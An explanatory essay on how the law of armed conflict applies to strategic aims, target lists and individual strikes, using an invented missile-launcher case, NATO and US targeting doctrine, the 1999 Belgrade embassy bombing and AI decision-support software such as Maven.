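# Strategic aims, target profiles and individual engagements in military targeting

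## The three decisions and the law that governs them

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to strike and match a weapon, or some other means, to each choice. It involves at least three decisions: what a campaign is for, what kinds of object a mission may strike, and whether force falls on a particular object at a particular moment. Different people usually make these decisions, at different times and on different information. The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, applies to all of them. (Whether a state may go to war in the first place is a separate question, for the UN Charter.)

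### An invented case: missile fire in a strait

Two states are at war. One fires missiles from its coast at merchant ships in a strait, and the other's government orders its forces to stop the attacks. The missiles come from mobile launchers, so the planners make mobile launchers the target category, the class of objects the mission may attack. They have an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person activates it. An officer activates it over 200 square kilometres of coast. It may search for two hours and strike at most four times. The area holds 5 launchers and 400 civilian lorries. At 14:20 the weapon's sensors detect one vehicle.

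The aim, "Stop the missile fire", does not specify a target. Planners could pursue it by striking ammunition stores or the radars that find the ships, or by escorting the convoys without any strikes on land. The aim also does not specify how much damage is enough. The other side might give up after losing three launchers, but destroying all five might achieve little if more are on the way. The decision to target launchers rests on a judgement about cause and effect, which can be wrong even if every later step goes well.

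The category must then be translated into a target profile that the weapon's sensors can use. This is the set of conditions, at least partly supplied by sensors, under which the weapon applies force. A profile for launchers might combine outline, heat and speed. It may miss a launcher under netting, and it may closely match a lorry with a crane folded along its back. Even a perfect profile does not specify which individual vehicle will be struck. This is the central point of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. According to the paper, users of such weapons do not choose the person or object that will trigger a strike, and probably will not know when or where the strike will come.

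The remaining decision is the engagement, the use of force against this vehicle at 14:20. Nobody could have known at activation whether the vehicle would be a launcher, who would be standing next to it or whether its crew would have climbed down to surrender. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the status of launchers as a class of military objectives gives no information about whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. In the strait there are 80 lorries for every launcher. The limit of four strikes caps the harm from a mistake, but those strikes could destroy four launchers, kill four lorry drivers or do some mixture of the two. Even a faultless mission would leave one launcher in working order.

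A reviewer therefore cannot infer from one sound decision that the next was sound. Even with a lawful aim and a sensible target category, a strike can hit a lorry mistaken for a launcher, or hit a real launcher but be unlawful because of where the launcher stood.

The weapon in the strait also differs in kind from the decision-support software that many headquarters already use. Under a US Department of Defense directive of January 2023, a weapon system counts as autonomous if no operator has to step in after activation for it to select and engage targets, and the ICRC's definition is close to that. In June 2026 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, proposed a definition under which the system must identify, select and engage targets. A decision-support system detects, ranks or recommends targets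 but applies no force, and a person must make at least one decision before its output leads to a strike. Sari's examples are Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that sorts drone video and satellite images, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data. If such software had flagged the 14:20 vehicle to an officer who then ordered a missile strike, the case would involve no autonomous weapon, even if the officer gave the decision little thought. Technical sophistication does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous either. The ICRC treats landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons but excludes systems whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

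All these definitions depend on the word "select", but there is no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. It could include both the planners' decision to target launchers and the weapon's later discovery of one vehicle, in which case people and machine select together. Or it could mean the discovery alone, which makes selection fully automatic but leaves out the human contribution. Sari prefers the broader reading and argues that the useful question is which parts of the selection people complete before activation and which they delegate. Distinguishing between aim, profile and engagement is one way to keep those parts separate.

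### How the three decisions relate to levels of command

The distinction is analytical, and military organisations do not divide their work along these lines. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has separate chapters for the strategic, operational and tactical levels, which correspond poorly to aim, profile and engagement. Roughly, political leaders and the most senior headquarters work at the strategic level, the commander who runs the campaign works at the operational level, and the subordinate commands whose forces carry out the strikes work at the tactical level.

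Every level of war has aims. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, in an edition superseded in 2018, calls for a logical and causal tie between targets and objectives at all three levels. A squadron commander in the strait may have the objective of keeping one shipping lane open until dark, which is an aim but not a strategic one. Strategic authorities can also decide on categories of targets and on single strikes. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the sets of targets that planners may develop. Under the US publication, the President or the Secretary of Defense must review and approve planned action against certain sensitive targets. If one of the five launchers stood in the courtyard of a famous mosque, a strike on it might well need that approval.

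"Target profile" gained currency in the debate on autonomous weapons and is not a standard term of targeting doctrine. The 2021 NATO edition added a long list of definitions, including "target set", "target type" and "target selection standards", but not "target profile". "Target selection standards" is probably the closest term. NATO operators must positively identify a target against these standards before they engage it, whereas a weapon applies a target profile without an operator intervening.

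Allies do not share a single definition of "target". NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability, lethal or not, to produce physical or psychological effects, so a broadcast can have a target. The United States recorded a reservation to the 2021 text because its own definition is narrower, covering only an entity or object that performs a function for the threat and that a force considers for engagement or other action. Both definitions identify only candidates for action, so listing something as a target does not make it lawful to attack.

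### The basic rules

The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict between states. It has 174 parties, not including the United States, which is still subject to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are found mainly in the Protocol and in parallel customary rules, which also cover civil wars.

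Most of the rules regulate "attacks". Article 49 defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a strike on a launcher is an attack whether the launcher is about to fire or is in its garage. The definition is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the two-hour mission is one attack or each strike is a separate attack, and whether the attack begins when the officer activates the weapon or when a vehicle triggers it.

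States and lawyers disagree about what counts as an attack and when it begins. The ICRC holds that each selection and engagement of a specific person or object is an attack, and that the attack begins at activation. On this view, the strait mission comprises up to four attacks, all of which began when the officer switched the weapon on. The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that they have no further opportunity to do so after activation. It also cites a precedent from the law on landmines, where several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine. The first argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that people must make the assessments. The ICRC's position also faces a difficulty if, as Sari argues, the duty to verify targets applies to the specific object that will be struck, because nobody could then fully meet that duty at activation.

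Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. This is why it matters whether the crew at 14:20 has its hands up.

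Distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. In an ICRC example that closely resembles the strait case, activating an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. If the ICRC is right, the officer needs good grounds *before* activation to expect that none of the 400 lorries will set the weapon off.

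Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Launchers, like tanks and warships, pass the first test by nature. A lorry can pass it by use, but only while that use lasts. If one of the lorries were hauling fresh missiles to a launcher, the attacker could treat it as a military objective during the run, but not once it went back to carrying cement. The ICRC argues from this that autonomous weapons are much better suited to objects that are military by nature than to objects whose status depends on how they are being used at the time.

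Proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, applies even when the object attacked is a military objective. It prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the test depend on what the attacker could foresee, not on what happened. There is no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian harm. Destroying a launcher offers a similar advantage whether it is on an empty beach or in a queue at a petrol station, but the expected harm is very different, and the officer who activates the weapon does not know in which of these places it will strike.

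If the vehicle is a civilian lorry, proportionality is not the relevant test. The driver's death is then not incidental to an attack on something else, because the lorry itself was the target. As Sari points out, proportionality presupposes an attack on a military objective, so attackers must first check what the vehicle is.

There is a long-running disagreement about how to assess military advantage when weighing it against civilian harm. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that the advantage comes from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts that several strikes may count together if they form a concerted attack with definite limits, for example against one air-defence system. So if the launchers in the strait work as one battery with a shared command post and radar, the officer may judge the value of each strike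 as part of the effort to break the battery. If they work independently, the advantage from each strike has to justify the harm that strike causes.

Article 57 sets out what an attacker must do beforehand to comply with these prohibitions. The attacker must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything "feasible" to verify the target and limit the harm. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker with more means therefore has greater duties. A force with a spare drone over the strait can, and therefore must, check more than a force without one. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution. In the ICRC's view, the assessment includes what would have been feasible with another weapon, so a planner may have to reject the autonomous weapon if another would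 let a person look before the strike.

A state that is not party to the Protocol is still bound by any of these rules that are also customary law. The ICRC published a study of customary law with numbered rules in 2005, and its position paper pairs the Protocol's articles with those rules.

| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | Art. 48 | 1 and 7 |
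| Definition of a military objective | Art. 52(2) | 8 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Art. 51(4) | 11 to 13 |
| No disproportionate attacks | Arts 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
| Constant care for civilians | Art. 57(1) | 15 |
| Verify that the target is a military objective | Art. 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that limit civilian harm | Art. 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Assess whether the expected harm would be excessive | Art. 57(2)(a)(iii) | 18 |
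| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Art. 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Warn civilians where circumstances permit | Art. 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Between objectives of similar value, choose the least dangerous to civilians | Art. 57(3) | 21 |

On this reading, the United States is bound by every rule in the table. But the study is the ICRC's statement of the law, and states may contest the details. One contested detail, the presumption of civilian status, directly affects the vehicle at 14:20. Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is in military use must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) contains a similar presumption for persons. When NATO included the presumption about objects in its 2021 doctrine, the United States entered a reservation stating that customary law contains no legal presumption of civilian status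 for persons or objects, and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allies could therefore apply different rules to the same doubtful lorry. The United States still accepts the requirement to verify targets, which is also in the Pentagon's law of war manual.

### Whom the precautions bind

The duties in Article 57(2)(a), which include verification, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, delegates disagreed about who these people were. Switzerland said the obligations "could concern the high commands only", and Austria likewise thought that only a higher level of command could take such precautions. This position had some merit, because a private under fire has no intelligence staff, and giving soldiers duties they cannot perform would not protect anyone. Switzerland attached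 a reservation to Article 57(2) when it ratified the Protocol in 1982 and withdrew it in 2005.

Sari finds that the dominant view in state practice today is that of the British armed forces' 2004 manual. The manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief and their planners down to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". Anyone who has any discretion in how the attack is carried out is responsible, whatever their rank.

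In the strait example, the test covers the planners who drew the search area and set the limit of four strikes. It also covers the officer who activates the weapon if she can do something other than obey, such as wait for the lorries to clear, shrink the area or refuse to launch. It does not cover a technician who fuels the weapon but has no say in its use. Whether it covers the engineers who built the recognition software is less clear. They may have shaped the outcome more than anyone else, but they probably finished their work with no particular attack in mind, and the phrase "plan or decide upon an attack" does not fit that work well.

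The more of an autonomous weapon's mission the planners fix in advance, the less discretion the officer at the end has, until she only presses a button on schedule. Under the British test, her duty to take precautions then shrinks and more of the responsibility passes to the planners. This is uncomfortable because the planners are furthest from the vehicle.

The treaty does not confine the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), to planners and deciders. A 1973 ICRC commentary explained that the draft treated those who launch an attack separately because earlier observations may prove partly wrong and circumstances may have changed since the planning. If an officer watching the weapon's video at 14:20 sees a cement lorry, she must do everything feasible to stop the strike, whoever planned the mission. If nobody is watching, the error becomes apparent to no one, and the duty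 is not triggered unless someone should have been watching. The weapon itself cannot bear the duty. The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination, even where machines carry out some of the technical tasks.

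## Turning a strategic aim into a list of approved targets

Armed forces turn an aim into particular targets through deliberate targeting, a planned process for developing, checking, approving and scheduling known targets. NATO runs it as a cycle of six phases. Suppose NATO is conducting the campaign in the strait, and its analysts have noticed a disused quarry three kilometres inland. A tunnel runs into the rock, and the launchers seem to go there to reload. The quarry is a simpler example than the launchers because it does not move, although planners can also schedule strikes on many mobile targets.

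The cycle described here comes from the November 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, which replaced the April 2016 edition. The British government's web page for the doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), was last updated in November 2021 and still carries that month's edition. In the table, the task force commander runs the campaign, and the component commanders lead its air, land, sea and special forces.

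| Phase | Who decides | Main information | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | North Atlantic Council on target sets and limits; task force commander on objectives | Political direction, study of the enemy and the area | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Task force commander or a delegate, at a validation board | Target folder, intelligence quality check, legal advice | Joint target list, restricted target list, no-strike list |
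| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff recommend, nobody approves yet | Weapon effects, exact coordinates, estimate of civilian harm | Target nomination list, draft prioritised list |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Task force commander, or a higher authority if the case exceeds the commander's powers | Draft list, remaining legal and operational points | Joint prioritised target list, and a separate list for each component |
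| 5. Mission planning and execution | Component commanders | Approved lists, latest intelligence | Orders such as the daily air tasking order |
| 6. Assessment | Task force commander, on staff advice | Damage reports, signs of change in the enemy's behaviour | Recommendations to strike again, stop or try something else |

### What the Council permits

The North Atlantic Council gives the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the alliance's senior operational commander, the objectives and limits of the operation, and approves the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how the military may use force. The Supreme Allied Commander and the task force commander then propose target sets, NATO's Military Committee endorses them and the Council approves them. A target set is a broad group of connected things that share a task or produce a common output. One set could be "coastal missile forces", which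 would include launchers, depots, radars and command posts. If the planners later want to hit a power station outside the approved sets, they have to go back to the Council for approval.

The Council's approval allows planners to develop targets within a set, but it does not establish that the quarry is a military objective, because the Council probably does not know about the quarry.

The task force commander also has to turn the aim into outcomes that the staff can observe and measure. NATO distinguishes measures of performance, which track whether forces carried out a task, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the task changed anything. "Four launchers destroyed" is a measure of performance, and "no missiles at shipping for ten days" is a measure of effectiveness. A staff that tracks only performance can work through its whole target list while attacks on shipping continue.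 An earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses the term "target servicing" for targeting that is disconnected from the commander's objectives and simply matches available weapons to available targets.

All this goes into the targeting annex of the operation plan, along with the names of those who may approve strikes, the criteria for identifying targets and the method for estimating civilian harm. Someone reviewing a strike afterwards should probably ask for the annex first, because it shows who was supposed to make the decision.

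### The quarry becomes a validated target

Target development begins by studying the enemy's missile force as a system. The force needs missiles, fuel, crews, radar data, orders and places to hide, and analysts look for the parts whose loss would do most to stop the firing. The quarry looks important because all five launchers appear to depend on it. If there were six more quarries like it, it would hardly be worth striking. The U.S. Air Force states the general principle that a target matters only so far as it enables enemy capabilities that the campaign must affect.

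Analysts then open an electronic folder on the quarry. They record what it is, where it is, what it looks like, what it does and why that matters. They then assess how its loss would affect the missile force and how the enemy might compensate, perhaps by reloading in a road tunnel the following night. Intelligence staff check the material's accuracy and coordinate it at least one level of command above the task force. Once the folder meets the required standard, the quarry goes onto the candidate target list, which holds unvalidated entries.

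The quality check deserves more attention than it usually gets. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, points out that a commander's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis, yet lawyers rarely discuss that analysis until a strike has caused unexpected civilian harm. "Launchers reload here" might be an inference from three satellite images and one intercepted call, but it may reach the commander as a single confident line. A lawyer who sees only that line can say whether a reloading site is a lawful target, but not whether launchers actually reload at this one. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, cites a 230-page Pentagon manual that warns, in bold type, that careless target development can in extreme cases damage the United States and its allies strategically.

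A validation board then reviews the quarry. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. They ask whether a strike would still serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. If so, the quarry moves to the joint target list. It is now a validated target, but nobody has approved a strike on it.

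NATO calls for formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, particularly in this phase and phase 4. Without these records, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the board examined the three images or just read the summary.

### Restricted and no-strike lists

Suppose a village school is 300 metres from the quarry. The commander could put the quarry on the restricted target list and forbid strikes during school hours. Entries on this list are valid military targets, but the commander or a higher authority has limited what forces may do to them. The entry must include the limit, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A restricted target can still appear on the prioritised list, in which case the pilots need to know about the restriction.

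The school itself belongs on the no-strike list, which covers objects that the law protects and others that the alliance has decided to spare as policy. According to a footnote in the NATO doctrine, what a strike on a listed object would violate depends on why the object was listed. A strike on a working clinic would normally be unlawful. If the Council had listed a railway bridge that the enemy army uses, because it wanted the bridge standing after the war, a strike on it would break orders but might not break the law of armed conflict.

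Allies disagree about the legal status of a protected building that the enemy is using. NATO gives the example of a hospital that has become a command post. It may become a target if it is empty, but if it still treats patients, it keeps its protected status and NATO classes it as "dual use". The United States objected that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that under NATO's wording an enemy could shield a command post by leaving a few patients in the building. Germany also called the treatment of dual-use facilities legally incorrect, because it considers a facility with both uses a military objective by definition. The American objection is persuasive, but it does not make such a hospital an easy target, because the patients still count in the proportionality assessment and the Geneva Conventions generally require a warning before a hospital loses its protection.

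### From validated target to order

In phase 3 the staff look for a way to achieve the effect. Bombers could collapse the tunnel mouth, or engineers might suggest cratering the only road in. The staff may also find a way that involves no strike. The U.S. Air Force describes a commander who, before fighting has begun, wants to stop an enemy from receiving satellite pictures. Diplomats could persuade a third country not to sell the pictures, or the government could buy them first. If the missile crews in the strait use commercial images to find ships, cutting off those images might achieve more than closing a quarry.

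If the staff choose bombs, they need exact coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. NATO cannot itself produce coordinates that are precise enough and relies on its members for them and for much of the weapons data. The result is a nomination and a draft list of targets in order of priority.

A coordination board reviews the draft and the task force commander approves it. The approved joint prioritised target list is a formal order to the component commanders, usually for a fixed period, such as the period covered by one air tasking order. Each component receives its own list, which may include targets that another component proposed. If the quarry ranks fortieth and there are only enough aircraft for 25 targets, the attack on it has to wait.

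Component commanders check that any target they pass down has been validated, but NATO is explicit that the lower commanders who receive the order still have their own legal responsibilities. The situation may have changed since the board met if, for example, villagers have started sheltering in the tunnel.

After a strike, assessors look at physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the enemy's whole system. The results can differ. For example, the bombs may have closed the tunnel and stopped launchers from reloading there, but the missile fire continues because the crews have moved to the road tunnel. Staff may then recommend another strike or a different approach. They also track civilian casualties, which should improve later estimates.

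### How expected civilian harm moves a decision upwards

NATO uses the American method for estimating collateral damage and has none of its own. The method has five levels in a 2009 version of the US instruction that later became public. Analysts begin by looking for civilian or protected objects near the target. If there is a risk, they consider the weapon, the fuse and the direction of attack, and finally estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be near the target by day or night. They stop at the first level where the risk is low enough.

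The estimate affects who may approve the strike. The Council authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation. The Supreme Allied Commander may keep some of that authority and pass the rest to the task force commander, who may delegate a smaller share to the component commanders. Actual figures are usually secret, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the air commander may approve strikes that analysts expect to kill no civilians, the task force commander may accept up to five deaths, and anything above that goes to the Supreme Allied Commander. A daytime strike on the quarry would probably kill eight people and a night strike two. By choosing the night strike, the planners save lives and keep the decision within the task force.

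A threshold therefore gives planners an incentive to reduce the expected harm, but it also gives analysts an incentive to find a reason to write five instead of six. A reviewer who sees many estimates just below a threshold should look closely at the assumptions about who was in the buildings.

If striking the quarry would exceed the task force commander's authority, the alliance's military headquarters convenes a Strategic Targeting Board, which can return the target for more work or send it to a clearance board. The Supreme Allied Commander can then approve the strike, reject it or refer it to the Council. Politically sensitive targets follow the same route. Meanwhile, the country whose aircraft would drop the bombs makes its own decision. Its representative can refer the target to the national capital or refuse to take part, even when the strike falls within NATO's limits.

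It is less clear how much restraint this produces. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them, so in these cases the requirement seems to have changed who made the decision but not the outcome. The threshold may have had some effect earlier in the process, because these figures do not include any strikes that planners redesigned or dropped to stay below it.

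The threshold also does not determine whether a strike is lawful. Killing two civilians to destroy an abandoned launcher might be excessive, while a strike expected to kill many more might be lawful if the target were important enough. NATO therefore requires the commander to decide whether the expected harm is excessive even when it is within the approved level. The commander also needs to know what the estimate leaves out. The 2009 method did not account for unknown people passing through the area, which is a serious gap for a quarry beside a road used by lorries.

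### How American doctrine differs

In their 2018 publication on joint targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe six phases that closely match NATO's. They add that staff can work on several steps at once, so the cycle need not be strictly sequential. A joint force commander can delegate both the validation of targets and the approval of the prioritised list, so the approver's rank does not reliably show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

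Some differences between American and NATO practice are organisational. In the American system, the air operations centre typically drafts the prioritised list, the joint force commander approves it, and the centre then uses it to plan air attacks. The United States recommended that NATO do the same. It also rejected NATO's requirement that a gender adviser review targets before validation. That adviser analyses how a strike might affect women, men, girls and boys differently. American practice requires reviews by intelligence, operations and legal staff.

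The United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations, including its narrower definition of a target. If NATO wanted to broadcast to fishermen in the strait and ask them to stay in port, the fishermen would be a target under NATO's definition but not under the American one, because they perform no function for the enemy. Two headquarters could therefore run the same broadcast through different procedures and keep different lists. Germany instead objected because it read the 2021 edition as confining targets to the adversary, and it stated that it would continue to include all the actors covered by the commander's plan. A reviewer should check what each ally counts as a target before comparing the lengths of their lists.

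The U.S. Air Force released a new edition of its targeting publication on 1 May 2026, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The new edition takes 50 revised definitions from a later version of the joint publication, adds requirements on mitigating and responding to civilian harm, and clarifies how targets pass through the six stages of the air tasking cycle.

### What the aim cannot make lawful

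The government's reasons for fighting do not change the status of the quarry. The preamble to Additional Protocol I provides that its rules apply regardless of the origin of a conflict or the causes that the parties claim to defend. The village clinic is therefore protected from attack even if the campaign in the strait is lawful self-defence. If the campaign is aggression, the leaders may be held responsible for starting the war, but a launcher is still a military objective for their forces. Both sides generally claim that their cause is just, so the rules would protect nobody if that claim allowed a side to relax them.

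The strategic aim does not change an object's status either. Suppose the president's brother owns a row of beach hotels, and analysts are confident that destroying them would stop the missile fire within a day. The hotels would still be civilian objects, because they contribute nothing to military action and because pressure on a government is not a military advantage in the legal sense.

On 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the attack legally acceptable insofar as it aimed to disrupt a military communications network. It doubted that the station's propaganda alone would have justified it. The attack's legality therefore depended on what the building did for the Yugoslav armed forces. This is why a target folder has to set out the object's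 military function as well as the effect planners want.

### Objects that sustain the war economy

States disagree about whether an object that contributes only money to a war can be a military objective. Suppose the coastal state pays for its missiles by exporting phosphate through a single terminal, which handles no weapons and supplies no fuel to the army. The Pentagon's law of war manual would allow the terminal to count as a military objective, because it treats an effective contribution to a state's "war-sustaining" capability as a contribution to military action. A standard precedent is the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed cotton that the Confederacy exported to pay for arms. From late 2015, the United States and its partners stepped up air strikes on the Islamic State group's oil business, including its tanker lorries, largely to cut off its income.

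The factual case for the American view is fairly strong. If one export pays for most of the missiles, striking the terminal could end the attacks more surely than hunting launchers along the coast, and a night strike on a loading pier might kill nobody. It seems odd for the law to forbid that strike while permitting a campaign that kills more people.

The ICRC and many lawyers reply that the treaty requires an effective contribution to *military action*, and that selling phosphate is not military action. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, considered the link between cotton exports and the fighting too remote. The theory is also hard to limit, because nearly every business that pays tax helps to fund a war. If it covers the terminal, it might also cover banks, supermarkets and the phosphate miners' employer.

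Defenders of the American position can answer that the other rules still apply, including the requirement of a definite military advantage and the rule of proportionality. But proportionality helps less here than it seems to, because once the terminal is classed as a military objective, its loss no longer counts as civilian harm, however many people made their living from it.

The narrower view fits the words of Article 52 better, and few other governments have publicly adopted the American one. On either view, a factory that makes missiles or a refinery that fuels the launchers contributes to military action. In an alliance, members could disagree over this when the Council considers a target set called "economic infrastructure". Reviewers can check the folder, which should show whether the enemy's forces use what the facility produces or only the revenue from selling it.

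### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that dealt in arms. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had received.

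George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives that July. The CIA had nominated the target, the only one it proposed in the campaign. The agency had the directorate's street address but no exact location. An officer estimated the position on a map by comparing the address with known addresses on nearby streets, using a land navigation technique taught to soldiers. Tenet called this method severely flawed for locating a bombing target.

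Checking the databases should have exposed the mistake, but the military and intelligence databases that reviewers consulted still listed the embassy at its old address across the river, although it had moved to its new building in 1996. A search for protected sites around the coordinates therefore found no embassy. American diplomats had visited the new building, but the reviewers didn't consult them. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate and told others, but they did not stop the strike. The aircraft was already on its way when he tried again on the evening of the attack.

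Tenet identified three failures: the method used to locate the directorate was flawed, the databases were out of date, and the review caught neither problem. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported claims that NATO had struck the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this. The committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal recommended against an investigation. It considered that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that criminal charges against senior leaders would be inappropriate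 because another agency had given them wrong information.

According to the official account, most of the process worked as designed. An arms directorate was a plausible military objective, so a legal review of the proposal could be sound even though the building had been misidentified. The estimate of civilian harm relied on the same identification. More reviewers would have helped only if they had brought in a separate source of information, such as a diplomat who had visited the embassy.

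NATO now addresses part of the problem by using trained staff for coordinates, setting standards for each stage of target development and requiring an intelligence check above the task force. Some of the dependence remains because analysts develop targets from entries in NATO's integrated database, which derives mainly from an American one, and the first version of the no-strike list comes from the same database. If an embassy is missing or in the wrong place there, the error can affect both the target folder and the list that is supposed to catch it. For the quarry, a reviewer would want at least one check that does not rely on that database, perhaps a recent photograph or someone who knows the valley.

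### Would a machine that writes target lists be making strategy?

Heather Roff, an American scholar of the ethics of war, argued in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) that the debate on autonomous weapons had focused too much on whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians and had neglected how target lists are produced. Someone who compiles such a list has to judge which objects matter to the commander's objectives, so on her account a machine that generated its own list would be taking over strategy.

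The quarry example supports much of this. The quarry was on the list because analysts had a theory about what would stop the missile fire. Other analysts might have chosen the radars, or advised escorting the convoys instead of bombing anything. If a machine had made the choice and the commander had approved its list without considering the alternatives, the campaign would have followed the machine's theory despite the human approval.

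But the automation that armed forces have described in detail does much less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software from Palantir, an American data company, that searches within a given distance of a proposed target for places on the no-strike list and in other datasets. The commander chooses the datasets and can run the check several times during the process. The software has to be given a target, and it plays no part in deciding whether that target would help to stop the missile fire. It would also have missed the embassy in 1999 with the databases of the time.

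Armed forces can combine separate tasks, though. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from a London defence institute, recommends clear frameworks for human control and accountability in automated targeting workflows. Suppose one program ranked the parts of the missile force, a second found the sites and a third drafted the priorities. Although each program's task would be modest, the commander could receive a list based on a theory that no person had chosen. Roff's argument would then apply, but it is much weaker if the staff have decided for themselves that closing the reloading sites will stop the missile fire, and use software only to find and check them.

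## Reviewing targets recommended by software

Suppose the task force in the strait has no autonomous weapon and uses decision-support software instead. The staff have already decided that launchers and their reloading sites matter. The software searches drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals, and an officer accepts or rejects each candidate target it produces. Because every missile strike requires a human decision, this arrangement may avoid the problem of a weapon that finds a vehicle to attack on its own, depending on what the officer can learn about one candidate before the next one appears.

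### What the software does and what the reviewer sees

Software is now used in several steps between the first sighting of an object and the list of approved targets. In detection, a program trained on labelled images marks whatever resembles a launcher and usually attaches a score. In matching, software links the sighting to an existing record, or pairs it with an aircraft that is in range and carries a suitable weapon. In cross-checking, it compares the candidate with other data, such as the no-strike list or last month's imagery. In ranking, it orders the remaining candidates, perhaps by importance or by how soon they are likely to move.

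False detections can outnumber correct ones. If the program finds 80 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of lorries, then on the invented coast, with 5 launchers and 400 lorries, it would mark 4 launchers and 20 lorries. The manufacturer could truthfully claim that the program clears 95 per cent of lorries, yet five out of six entries on the list would be wrong. Raising the score needed to get on the list would remove some lorries and probably one or two launchers. Somebody has to choose that threshold, often long before the operation, and the reviewing officer may not know what it is.

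For each recommended target, a reviewer might see a dot on a map, a cropped image, a label and a score. With a decent image, she can reject a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a launcher, but she can do nothing about a launcher that never reached the list. She may also not realise that the "second source" confirming a site is a database entry that someone made from the same satellite picture. She must look for evidence if her instructions require her to state what the object is, but if she only has to object to entries that seem wrong, any entry she doesn't question counts as approved.

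### Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, but "Maven" now usually refers to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map and lets staff manage a target from first sighting to strike. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command uses the system. The article also describes a memo by Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, on making it a "program of record" with stable funding.

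In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. The command had also tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but Moore said it frequently performed worse than people.

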